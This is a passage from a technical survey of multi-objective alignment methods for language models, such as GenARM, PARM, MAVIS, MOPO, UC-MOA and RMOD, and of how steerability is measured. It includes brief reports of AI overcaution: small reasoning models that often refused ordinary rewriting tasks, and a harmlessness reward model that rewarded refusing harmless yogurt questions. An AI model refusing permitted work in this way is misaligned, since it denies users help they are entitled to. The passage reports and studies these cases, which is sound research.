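The reward model learns from pairs of responses in the usual way, by giving the preferred response a higher total score across its tokens. Once trained, it scores every possible next token in one pass. Xu and colleagues prove that a sum of token log-probabilities can express any reward, because subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt turns any reward into a log-probability without changing the preferences or the best policy.

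With one reward model $q_i$ per dimension, the probability of the next token is

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \prod_i q_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{w_i/\beta}.$$

Suppose the frozen model gives a token 40% and the only other candidate 60%. The helpfulness reward model gives the two tokens 0.9 and 0.1, respectively, and the harmlessness reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, equal preference weights raise the first token's probability to 50%, and weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness raise it to 75%. Like MOD, this rule is only approximate for single tokens.

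Xu and colleagues tested GenARM on helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, using GPT-4 as the judge. It achieved a better Pareto front between the two than parameter averaging and did about as well as multi-objective RLHF. When asked how to post a tweet that looks like it came from the president, a model trained only for helpfulness explained how, and one trained only for harmlessness refused. GenARM, with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, advised against it and suggested a parody account.

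In this test, the helpfulness coefficient rose from 0 to 1 as the harmlessness coefficient fell from 5 to 0, so the coefficients were not ordinary preference weights. Separately trained reward models don't necessarily share a scale, so a developer may have to find suitable coefficient ranges by trial and error.

### PARM and UniARM: one reward model for every setting

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, object that GenARM's reward models know nothing of each other and may conflict when combined, and that running all of them is slow. PARM replaces them with a single reward model that takes the preference weights as an input. In each adapted layer, its parameters are

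$$W = W_0 + s\,\big(B_1C_1A_1 + B_2\,C_2(\mathbf{w})\,A_2\big).$$

The frozen parameters are $W_0$, and $s$ is a fixed scale. $A_2$ condenses the layer's input to four numbers, $C_2(\mathbf{w})$ mixes them, and $B_2$ expands them to the layer's output size. $C_2$ is a 4 × 4 matrix that a small linear layer calculates from the preference weights. The other term, $B_1C_1A_1$, is the same for every user and holds what the dimensions have in common. As the preference weights change, Panacea's adapter can only make each learned pattern stronger or weaker, while PARM's $C_2$ can connect any of its four inputs to any of its four outputs.

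At each training step, PARM draws preference weights at random, computes the usual pairwise loss on each dimension's own data, and takes the weighted sum of the losses. The datasets for different dimensions don't need to contain the same responses. If a pair's labels conflict between two dimensions, they cancel at equal weights, as they do in the weighted sum of DPO losses.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, change both the adapter and the loss. (This group is separate from the one behind Bone Soups.) UniARM calculates one set of features for all users and then adjusts them. It turns a short description of each dimension into a vector, averages the vectors according to the preference weights, and uses the result to calculate a scaling factor $\gamma$ and a shift $\eta$ for every feature $h$:

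$$\tilde h = (1+\gamma)\,h + \eta .$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\eta = -0.2$, a feature of 2.0 becomes 2.8. The new loss also labels each pair by which response has the higher weighted sum of rewards. This label can indicate a preferred response when the separate labels cancel out.

### Results on safety and assistant tasks

Both groups trained 7-billion-parameter reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, then used them to guide Alpaca models with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Each cell gives the hypervolume, followed by the average weighted sum over eleven settings.

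| Method | Results in Lin and colleagues | Results in Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups, 7B | 69.79 / 1.40 | 68.54 / 1.61 |
| MOD, 7B | 89.96 / 2.15 | 88.73 / 2.36 |
| GenARM, 7B | 99.34 / 0.80 | 97.68 / 1.78 |
| PARM, 7B | 113.38 / 2.59 | 108.95 / 2.75 |
| UniARM, 7B | – | 129.16 / 3.58 |
| GenARM, 65B | 114.76 / 1.81 | 111.72 / 1.99 |
| PARM, 65B | 121.73 / 3.46 | 120.85 / 3.52 |
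| UniARM, 65B | – | 131.81 / 3.76 |

The methods rank in the same order by hypervolume in both papers. The reward model's quality also mattered more than the main model's size here, since the small Alpaca guided by UniARM had a higher hypervolume than the large one guided by PARM.

The average weighted sum, which both papers call a measure of how closely responses match the requested preferences, is only a rough one. In the first section's example, policy B averages 6.0 over eleven settings without steering, and perfect steering between A, B and C averages 6.8. GenARM's average also more than doubled between the two papers while its hypervolume hardly changed.

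Some of PARM's lead over GenARM may come from the setup. Lin and colleagues trained PARM for two passes through the safety data and GenARM for one. They also used coefficients that sum to one, whereas Xu and colleagues had used a wider range for harmlessness. When Lin and colleagues replaced PARM's adapter with Panacea's, the hypervolume fell to 101.81, barely above GenARM's. The form of the adapter therefore matters at least as much as training one reward model for all settings.

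Xie and colleagues found that most of UniARM's gain over PARM comes from its new adapter, which raised the hypervolume from 108.95 to 123.53. Adding the extra loss raised it to 129.16. They labeled the training pairs with the same reward models that scored the results, which may have inflated UniARM's scores.

The assistant task added humor as a third dimension. Lin and colleagues guided Llama 2 7B with 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, and PARM reached a hypervolume of 82.12, compared with 44.38 for GenARM. Both methods trained for one pass through the data this time, so extra training can't explain the difference. Xie and colleagues guided a 13-billion-parameter model with 7-billion-parameter reward models and applied much stronger guidance. PARM's lead over GenARM was smaller in their test, at 119.16 to 97.37, and UniARM reached 125.62.

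A small reward model can steer a larger model that the developer can't afford to train, but it doesn't always recover the full benefit of training that model. In a test of general answer quality, Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 70-billion-parameter model. This closed more than 70% of the gap between the large model without DPO training and the same model with it when they measured both against a small model, and about 50% to 60% when they measured against GPT-4.

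Neither Lin et al. nor Xie et al. compared their method with a conditioned policy such as MAESTRO, and both sets of results come from base models released in 2023.

### MAVIS: predicting the final reward

*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) guides a frozen model with small value models, one for each dimension. A value model predicts the reward of the finished response from the part written so far. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this prediction as how promising a partial answer is if the model continues it to the end. Earlier, *Value Augmented Sampling* (Han and colleagues, 2024) used such predictions to guide generation toward a single reward.

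At each token, MAVIS combines the predictions $V_i$ according to the preference weights and shifts the base model's probabilities toward tokens with a higher total. The basic form of this rule is

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\; e^{\sum_i w_iV_i(x,y_{\le t})/\beta}.$$

Suppose the base model is equally likely to open with "Deer" or "Before". The value models predict final scores of 7 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness after "Deer", and 6 for both after "Before". With $\beta = 1$ and preference weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the weighted totals are 6.2 for "Deer" and 6.0 for "Before", so "Deer" has a 55% chance of being chosen. With equal weights, the totals are 5.0 and 6.0, and its chance drops to 27%.

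Value models predict how the rest of a response will turn out, which MOD's token rule doesn't do. But each prediction is only accurate for a particular way of continuing the response. If a value model was trained on the unguided model's responses, its predictions don't account for guidance also improving the later tokens. Carleton and colleagues train their value models in repeated rounds, with an algorithm designed to improve the guided policy each time.

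They report a better front than either combining models fine-tuned for separate dimensions or using a single value model conditioned on the preference weights. The second result seems to conflict with PARM's success. One possible reason is that expected rewards can be added if all the value models assume the same way of continuing, so separate training does less harm to them than to GenARM's log-probability scores. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

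Other evidence is less favorable to value models. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) found that value models were better at judging chunks of text, but scores derived from log-probabilities worked better for single tokens. This suggests that value models are better suited to systems like Swiss-Knife, which choose among longer continuations.

### Memory, computation and new dimensions

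The table compares the methods for three reward dimensions, a 70-billion-parameter main model and 7-billion-parameter guiding models. The number of parameters used per token is a rough guide to the computation required.

| Method | Models run for each token | Parameters per token | To add a dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | 1 merged model | 70 billion | train another large model |
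| MOD | 3 large models | 210 billion | train another large model |
| GenARM | 1 large, 3 small | 91 billion | train another small reward model |
| MAVIS | 1 large, 3 small | 91 billion or more | train another small value model |
| PARM and UniARM | 1 large, 1 small | 77 billion | retrain the shared reward model |

MAVIS may need more computation because a value model that outputs a single number has to score each candidate token separately. At two bytes per parameter, MOD's three models need about 420 gigabytes of memory, compared with 140 for one. Storing the models as adapters on a shared base avoids most of the extra memory, but each adapter still needs its own pass for every token.

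Lin and colleagues say PARM speeds up generation by a factor equal to the number of dimensions, but the speedup applies only to the reward models' share of the work. With three dimensions and the smallest reward models, GenARM took 48.4 seconds to write 512 tokens and PARM took 39.0. The difference was larger when the reward models were about half the size of the main model. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GenARM took 18.6 seconds to write 128 tokens, while PARM and UniARM each took 8.7.

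GenARM and MAVIS make it easy to add a dimension because the existing models don't have to change, although the developer still has to put the new scores on a suitable scale. PARM and UniARM have to be retrained on the new trade-offs, but this takes fairly little compute because only one small adapter is trained. MOD, GenARM and MAVIS also make it easier to serve many users at once, because everyone shares the same models and only the final mixing of probabilities depends on the user's setting. In PARM and UniARM, the setting changes the reward model itself.

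All these methods reduce training but need more computation for every token, so the extra computation grows with use. By Li and colleagues' figures, mixing three specialists' outputs saves 84 hours of training compared with five runs of multi-objective RLHF, but the extra computation would cancel that saving after the equivalent of 40 hours of ordinary generation on the same hardware. MOD saves no training compared with parameter averaging, which uses the same specialists, so its extra computation is worthwhile only if it produces better trade-offs. Small reward models are easier to justify when the main model is too large to fine-tune, since they add relatively little computation per token.

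## Constraints, minimum levels and non-linear preferences

Most of the methods so far take preference weights and aim for the highest weighted sum of rewards. Some trade-offs never have the highest sum, whatever the weights. In the earlier hunting question, the plain list (A) scores 8 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, and the refusal (C) scores 2 and 8. Suppose there is no good compromise at (6,6), and the only other policy is E, whose vague answer scores 4 on both.

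A and C are each worse than E on one quality, so neither dominates it and E is on the Pareto front. With a preference weight of $w$ on helpfulness, the weighted sum is $2+6w$ for A and $8-6w$ for C. At least one of these is always 5 or more, while the sum for E is always 4, so no weights select E. Researchers call such a policy an unsupported point. A user who can't accept a score below 3 on either quality would want E, but can't get it by choosing weights.

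### Do weighted sums miss part of the front?

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues make the common claim that a fixed weighted sum can't reach the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, where the front bends inward. Each set of weights defines the slope of a straight line. As the line slides outward across the achievable scores, the last policy it touches has the highest weighted sum. E lies in a dent between A and C, so no set of weights makes it the last policy touched.

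This is correct for a fixed list of policies, but a developer can also choose between policies at random. If a coin flip sends each request to A or C, the average score is (5,5), which beats E on both qualities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a random mixture of two policies earns the same mixture of their average rewards. The average scores of all possible mixtures therefore form a convex set, meaning one without dents. Every point on its front has the highest weighted sum, possibly tied, for some weights. Roijers and colleagues point out that mixing the policies selected by weighted sums is then enough to build the whole front.

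Language models already choose their words at random, so the claim needs a different justification. One justification is that the argument requires every mixture to be available, and real methods rule some out. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example in which a policy must always pick the same option, and weighted sums miss some of the best options. A model that always writes its most probable token is also deterministic. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) finds that weighted sums also miss parts of the front when the networks have limited capacity, and fixes this by choosing at random between two networks. Training may also fail to find the best policy for a given set of weights. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that convergence guarantees for convex problems don't carry over directly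 to neural policies.

Flat stretches in a convex front cause another difficulty. The mixtures of A and C lie on a straight line from (8,2) to (2,8). At equal weights they all tie at 5, and any other weights select A or C alone, so a user can't use weights to request the (5,5) mixture specifically. The KL penalty helps because it leaves a single best policy for each set of weights. If the reference model finds A's, C's and E's answers equally likely and $\beta = 1$, equal weights give A and C 42% of the time each and E 16%, for an average of about 4.8 on both qualities. Weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness give averages of 6.3 and 3.5, whereas without the penalty they would give A every time.

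The last difficulty is that users receive single responses, not averages. In this table, every response has the same scores as its policy.

| Policy | Average scores | Weighted sum at 0.5/0.5 | Lower of the two scores in each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8,2) | 5 | 2 |
| C | (2,8) | 5 | 2 |
| E | (4,4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between A and C | (5,5) | 5 | 2 |

The coin flip has a better average than E, but it never gives an acceptable answer to the user who needs at least 3 on both qualities. This is the best reason to use something other than a weighted sum, but it applies only if the replacement is used to evaluate individual responses rather than averages.

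### MOPO: minimum levels for all dimensions but one

Instead of weighting the dimensions, a developer can maximize one and require a minimum level on each of the others. If the average harmlessness must be at least 5, the most helpful mixture of A and C is the even coin flip, which no weights could single out. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, developed a method of this kind called MOPO. It learns from pairwise comparisons and solves

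$$\max_\pi\; P_1(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_k(\pi)\ge b_k \ \text{ for every other dimension } k.$$

Here $P_k(\pi)$ is the policy's win rate on dimension $k$ (the probability that a judge prefers its response to one from a comparison policy), and $b_k$ is the minimum win rate.

To solve this, MOPO gives each minimum a multiplier $\lambda_k$, which rises while the policy is below the minimum and falls while it is above. For given multipliers, it maximizes $P_1 + \sum_k \lambda_k P_k$ minus the KL penalty. With two dimensions and a multiplier of 0.5, this amounts to preference weights of two thirds and one third. MOPO therefore still uses a weighted sum, but the developer sets only the minimums and the algorithm finds the weights. Since win rates estimated from limited data may be too high, MOPO applies each minimum to a deliberately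 low estimate.

The practical version weakens the minimums considerably. Agnihotri and colleagues say suitable values are unknown in advance, so they regularly reset each minimum to a fixed fraction of the level an earlier version of the policy reached. If the policy had a harmlessness win rate of 0.60 and the fraction is 0.9, the next minimum is 0.54. If the win rate then drops to 0.54, the minimum after that is 0.49. This discourages sudden losses but doesn't keep harmlessness above a chosen level.

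Agnihotri and colleagues motivate MOPO with two toy problems in which a policy sees a number $x$ and picks a number $y$, both between 0 and 1. DPO on a weighted sum of the rewards missed large parts of the Pareto front, while a constrained policy came close to it. In the first problem, the weighted sum can't be the cause, because maximizing it exactly would give every $y$ on the front, from 0 to 0.25, as the weights change (the rewards depend on $y$ through $\sqrt{y}-y$ and $-y^2$). In the second problem, the weighted sum does select only $y=0$ or $y=1$. At $x=0$, however, a coin flip between those two gives average rewards of 0.50 and −0.35, both higher than the 0.25 and −0.41 from always picking $y=0.5$.

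On real models, MOPO did as well as or better than other methods in most tests. With Llama 3.1 8B, MOPO scored 0.48 on helpfulness and 0.46 on harmlessness, while PARM scored 0.40 and 0.42, and Rewards-in-Context scored 0.41 and 0.47. With Mistral 7B, PARM was slightly ahead. When Agnihotri and colleagues added humor as a third dimension, MOPO scored higher than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 vs. 0.31) and humor (0.22 vs. 0.17) but lower on harmlessness (0.17 vs. 0.23).

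MOPO has two drawbacks for steering. First, the minimums are training settings, so a user can't change them at inference. Agnihotri and colleagues plotted their fronts by varying these settings. Second, the minimums apply to averages. In a test where responses had to stay within a range of lengths, the mean length was always in the range, but the constraint allows individual responses to be too short or too long.

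### UC-MOA: a choice of non-linear utility functions

A utility function turns a response's reward vector into one number that measures how satisfied a user would be. The weighted sum is the simplest example. If the utility is instead the lower of the two scores, E has a utility of 4 and the coin flip has a utility of 2, because the utility is calculated for each response before averaging.

*UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) conditions one model on a library of such functions, usually ten. Each is a small neural network with non-negative parameters, so a higher reward never lowers the utility. Training pushes the functions to differ in their values and in how steeply they respond to each reward. Cheng and colleagues then apply every function to each response in a dataset and convert the results to percentiles. They label each prompt with the number of the function that gives its response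 the highest percentile. The model learns to write each response from its labeled prompt, much as in SteerLM, and then trains on its own best responses, labeled the same way.

At inference, a user can give preference weights or score a few example responses, and the system uses either to pick a function. If the user gives weights, the system turns them into target scores and selects the function with the highest output at that target. Weights alone can't express a non-linear preference. This method also compares the functions' raw outputs, without the percentiles used in training, so a function that tends to give high numbers could be selected for many users. Scoring examples can express a non-linear preference, because the system looks for the function that best reproduces the user's scores.

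Cheng and colleagues prove that no other policy is at least as good for every increasing utility function and better for some. But the proof assumes that the model maximizes the utility named by its label, and training on labeled examples doesn't guarantee this. In the only such test they report, responses requested under the ninth function averaged 0.68 on that function's normalized scale and between 0.49 and 0.58 on the scales of the other functions.

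UC-MOA's fronts were generally better than those of Rewards-in-Context, and it trained on the assistant task in 11.3 GPU hours instead of 20.3. Replacing the library with linear functions made the fronts somewhat worse. This is weak evidence that users need non-linear functions, because the fronts plot average rewards, for which weighted sums should be enough. The linear functions may also have been poorly chosen. Cheng and colleagues drew the coefficients from the unit circle, and if they used the whole circle, some coefficients were negative and favored responses with lower rewards.

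The UC-MOA paper includes a user study, which is rare in this field. Twelve volunteers each compared an answer from UC-MOA with one from Rewards-in-Context on five prompts, such as a request for a funny explanation of quantum computing for a 12-year-old. UC-MOA won 46 of the 60 votes (77%), and the volunteers praised answers that combined jokes with concrete advice.

The study doesn't test steering, however, because nobody stated a preference between humor and helpfulness and then judged whether the answer matched it. According to the main text, raters chose the answer that better satisfied both qualities, but their instructions mentioned only humor and asked which answer they preferred. Cheng and colleagues report that a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, but their test treats the 60 votes as independent, although all twelve people judged the same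 five pairs. Even if UC-MOA had won on all five prompts, chance alone would produce a sweep by one side or the other about 6% of the time. The answers were also cut to two sentences. The study suggests that people liked these particular answers, but it provides little evidence on whether a non-linear utility fits their preferences better than a weighted sum.

### Changing the preference weights during training

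Lu and colleagues keep the weighted sum but adjust its weights during training. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve math problems correctly, concisely and clearly, and found that it learned to be concise much faster than accurate. With fixed weights, an objective keeps its full share of the training signal even after it stops improving.

In their first method, the developer provides preference weights, and the algorithm multiplies every reward by

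$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV}),$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ is the hypervolume that the latest version of the model adds to the front of earlier versions. The multiplier is 0.5 when nothing improves and approaches 2 for a large gain. It is the same for all three objectives, so it changes how strongly the model learns but not the trade-off it learns. GRPO's usual standardization should even cancel out a shared multiplier. The improvement that Lu and colleagues report with GRPO, such as an increase in accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0%, may therefore be chance.

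Their second method doesn't require the developer to set weights. It starts with equal weights and raises the weight of any objective whose gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others', meaning that learning that objective would also help with the others. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. With GRPO, this method matched the best fixed weights on accuracy (83.6%) and shortened the average solution from 831 tokens to 650.

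These results show that changing weights can make training more efficient, but not that it reaches points that fixed weights can't. Lu and colleagues compared their methods with only three fixed settings. They also argue that randomness in a model's responses makes the front harder to cover, although randomness makes the set of averages convex. Gains were limited on two other models, where shorter answers were less accurate. Users need a steerable policy for this kind of conflict, and neither method gives them a setting to change at inference.

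*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) also chooses the combination of objectives automatically. Its method stops at a Pareto stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves every objective at once. There are usually many such points, and the user cannot choose which one the model reaches.

### Robust Multi-Objective Decoding: helping the worst-served dimension

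Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, adjust the weights during generation instead. Their method, RMOD, uses value models, as MAVIS does. With $V_i$ as the predicted reward on dimension $i$, it solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\mathbf{w}}\;\; \lambda\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

so the policy does as well as possible under the least favorable preference weights. A large $\lambda$ concentrates the weights on the worst-served dimension, and a small one keeps them nearly equal.

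In the main experiments, RMOD drafts 16 continuations of 16 tokens each, computes the least favorable weights for them, and keeps the continuation with the highest weighted sum. Suppose one continuation has predicted scores of 7 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and another has 6 and 4. With equal weights, both score 5. The least favorable weighting puts all the weight on harmlessness, so RMOD picks the second continuation when $\lambda$ is large.

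RMOD still picks a single continuation by weighted sum, so it can't choose an unsupported point. Among continuations predicted to score (8,2), (4,4) and (2,8), it would pick one of the extremes, while a rule that compared each continuation's lowest score would pick (4,4). RMOD can partly make up for this in later blocks, since it computes new weights for every block of tokens.

The method also needs scores that are comparable across dimensions. Adding 10 to every harmlessness score doesn't change a Bradley–Terry model's predictions or the ranking by weighted sum, but it could make helpfulness the lowest-scoring dimension. Any minimum level set on raw scores has the same problem. MOPO avoids it by using win rates.

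Son and colleagues counted an answer as a win if the lower of its helpfulness and harmlessness scores was higher than the lower score of the reference model's answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD won 59.1% of the time and decoding with equal weights won 57.6%. With about 1,000 test prompts, that difference could easily be noise. The advantage was clearer when reward models scored the answers, and RMOD stayed ahead of equal weights with up to ten dimensions, although both methods got worse as the number grew. RMOD took less than 4.5% longer than decoding with fixed weights, but about ten times as long as ordinary generation. A model fine-tuned on RMOD's answers had no such delay and still won 57.9% of the time.

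RMOD suits a developer who doesn't know what users want and hopes to avoid a very bad result on any dimension. It takes no input from the user, so the hunter and the homework service would get the same answer. MAESTRO instead uses worst cases to decide which settings need more training, and the user still chooses the setting.

### Tradable objectives and fixed constraints

Under a weighted sum, enough of one quality can make up for any loss of another. That may be fine for humor and brevity, but many people would not accept instructions that could get someone killed, however good the response was in other ways.

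*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* proposes separating fixed constraints from objectives that can be traded off against each other, by combining safe reinforcement learning for the constraints with multi-objective reinforcement learning for the objectives. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) draws a similar line between vetoes and trade-offs, and recommends testing whether a veto holds under pressure instead of measuring average helpfulness.

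*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) formalizes this idea. Preference weights cover only the tradable objectives, and each of the others has a fixed minimum. A user could then weigh helpfulness against humor, for example, while the developer sets the minimum for harmlessness. But if the minimum applies to an average score, it works poorly as a veto, because a veto has to check every response. When 99 responses score 6 on harmlessness and one scores −90, the average is 5.04, which satisfies a minimum of 5.

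It also matters who sets the constraints. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) objects to training one set of safety rules into a model for everyone, because what counts as safe depends on the context and changing the rules requires retraining. The plain list of animals is appropriate for an adult hunter and perhaps not for a child, so a fixed minimum would be wrong for one of them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It accepts that humanity has no single set of values, but argues that some values produce failing societies and that developers shouldn't aim for aggregated human preferences. Someone would still have to decide which values produce failing societies.

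When a constraint is fixed, users can't reduce the effect of its errors. Users could give less weight to the harmlessness model that rewarded refusals to discuss the benefits of yogurt if it were a tradable dimension, but as a fixed minimum it could block the question for everyone. This is a reason for developers to keep the list of fixed constraints short and test each one on harmless requests. It is also a reason to let the operator of a service adjust the constraints that depend on its audience, within limits that the developer sets for severe harms.

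## Measuring whether the model follows the requested trade-off

A user who raises the preference weight on helpfulness expects a more helpful answer. The hypervolume can't show whether this happens, because it depends only on the set of scores a model reached, not on which setting produced each one. In the first section's example, a good model answers like policy C at low helpfulness weights, like B at middle weights and like A at high ones. If a programming mistake reversed the control, users who want help would get refusals and users who want caution would get the plain list, but the hypervolume would still be 44.

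De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, and argue that other common measures miss controllability too. Expected utility, for example, averages the weighted sum over many preference weights, but for each weight it uses the best policy in the whole set instead of the policy the model followed. Over eleven evenly spaced settings, expected utility is 6.8 for both the correct control and the reversed one, but users of the reversed control get an average weighted sum of 3.7.

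The problem also appears in real results. Karmakar and colleagues ran an unsteered model, which ignores the preference weights, at the same seven settings as their steered methods. Its hypervolume was 0.495, higher than three of the steered methods' (0.471, 0.396 and 0.163). Random variation made some of its results better on one quality and worse on another, so four of the seven lay on its own Pareto front, as many as for their system Swiss-Knife.

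### Checks on the setting itself

The span of a dimension measures how far its score moves, but random variation gives every model some span. Running an unsteered model at every setting shows how much span to expect by chance.

Reversal counts also need to be compared with those expected from a model that ignores the setting. For such a model, each step is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, so ten steps produce about five reversals. Karouzos and Aletras found about five on each dimension for their prompt-conditioned Olmo model and none for LambdaMix.

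Kendall's tau, the rank correlation that He and colleagues used, measures how consistently pairs of settings are in the right order. Suppose helpfulness weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give scores of 2, 3, 5, 4 and 8. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order and one is not, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Spearman's correlation, which also takes account of how far each score is from its correct rank, is 0.9.

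De las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend these correlations, but they are based on ranks, so they don't measure the size of each change. A model whose scores rise from 5.00 to 5.04 in steps of 0.01 gets a perfect correlation, although no user would notice the difference. A perfect policy can also get less than 1. If it moves between A, B and C over eleven settings, 15 of the 55 pairs of settings are ties, so tau without a correction for ties is 40/55 = 0.73.

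Spacing measures describe how evenly or densely the results cover the front. Sparsity, one such measure, sums the squared gaps between neighboring scores on every dimension and divides by the number of gaps between neighboring points. Lower values are supposed to be better. Sparsity is 20 for A, B and C, but 0.02 for three nearly identical policies at (5.9,6.1), (6,6) and (6.1,5.9). *LEMUR* (2026) warns against reading sparsity without the hypervolume, because a front that collapses to one point gets a low, apparently favorable value.

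To find the setting where users are served worst, a developer has to compare each weighted sum with the best one achievable at that setting. MAESTRO doesn't make this comparison. For example, Policy B alone gets a weighted sum of 6 at every setting, but a user at either extreme could have had 8.

### Steering error, miscalibration and side effects

These checks compare settings with each other, and a user may instead want a particular level of some attribute. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured how closely language models meet such requests when they rewrite a text. They describe each text by four attributes, which a program calculates:

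- reading difficulty, from the length of words and sentences
- formality, from the proportions of nouns, pronouns, verbs and other parts of speech
- diversity of vocabulary
- length in words

Each attribute's scale runs from 0 to 1 and covers the middle 95% of the 8,303 source texts. For reading difficulty, that range is roughly US grade 3 to grade 13.

Write $\mathbf{z}_0$ for the attributes of the original text, $\mathbf{z}^*$ for the requested ones and $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ for those of the rewrite. The steering error is the distance $\lVert \mathbf{z}^*-\hat{\mathbf{z}}\rVert$. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the direction of the request and a part at right angles to it:

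$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\text{error along the request}}{\lVert \mathbf{z}^*-\mathbf{z}_0\rVert},\qquad \text{side-effect share}=\frac{\text{error at right angles}}{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{z}}-\mathbf{z}_0\rVert}.$$

Suppose a text scores 0.5 for both reading difficulty and formality, and the user asks for a difficulty of 0.8 with no change in formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.7 on both. The steering error is the distance between the requested and returned scores, $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2}=0.224$. Difficulty fell 0.1 short of the requested change of 0.3, so miscalibration is $0.1/0.3=0.33$. The text moved a total distance of $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}=0.283$, and the unwanted change in formality was 0.2, so the side-effect share, also called orthogonality, is $0.2/0.283=0.71$.

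The side-effect share depends on the direction of a change, not its size. A rewrite that leaves difficulty unchanged has a share of 1 whether it raises formality by 0.02 or 0.4. A model can get a share of zero by returning the original text, although its miscalibration is then 1.

The main test by Chang and colleagues has 2,048 goals, 32 for each of 64 texts from news stories, Reddit posts, novels and television summaries. Each goal changes three attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7 and leaves the fourth alone. The researchers drew the goals evenly, so that rare combinations such as "more formal but shorter" count as much as common ones. The prompts describe the size of each change in words, with "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. The researchers grouped both requests and results into these same ranges before measuring the error, to avoid penalizing a model for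 the vagueness of the words.

### Results for different models

Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random targets. The way the researchers drew the goals suggests that returning every text unchanged would give an error of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, so the model removed only about a third of the distance to the goal. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, with a median error of 0.429.

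Larger models were better at changing attributes by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for Llama-3.1-70B. But even the lowest side-effect share, 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B, was high. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. So did OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, although they often refused or cut off their answers.

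Many side effects came from attributes that changed together. When a prompt asked Llama-3.3-70B for harder text and didn't mention formality, the text usually also became more formal. The model's error was 0.404 when a user wanted both attributes to move in the same direction and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues chose measures that can vary independently, so a writer could make text both difficult and informal by using long sentences with many pronouns and verbs.

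### Prompting, repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

Changing the prompt brought the amount of change closer to what was requested but did little to reduce side effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding specific editing instructions and removing an instruction to change nothing else lowered miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The median side-effect share stayed close to 1 under most prompts.

Best-of-N sampling generates several rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four samples, Llama-3.1-8B reached an error of 0.404 and a side-effect share of 0.673, better than any model achieved with a single sample. The model could therefore produce better rewrites than it usually did. Each doubling of the number of samples lowered the error by at most 0.031, so further gains soon required many more samples.

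Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on a simpler task. It covered only reading difficulty and formality, and each request was to change one of them. The table gives averages for 1,024 goals on new texts.

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one sample | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Original model, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
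| Trained to reduce miscalibration | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error cut that error by more than half, but the side-effect share rose slightly. That measure unfairly favored the original model, which copied the text unchanged for 13% of the goals, while the trained model never did. A test should report both kinds of error, because each of the two partial rewards improved its own measure but left the other worse than training on the full error did.

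After training, the model also seemed to control the two attributes more independently, but mostly because it got worse when a user asked for changes that went together. The side-effect share for these requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the share for opposite changes fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. This narrowed the gap from 0.114 to 0.005, which Chang and colleagues count as progress.

### Reaching a level and matching a request

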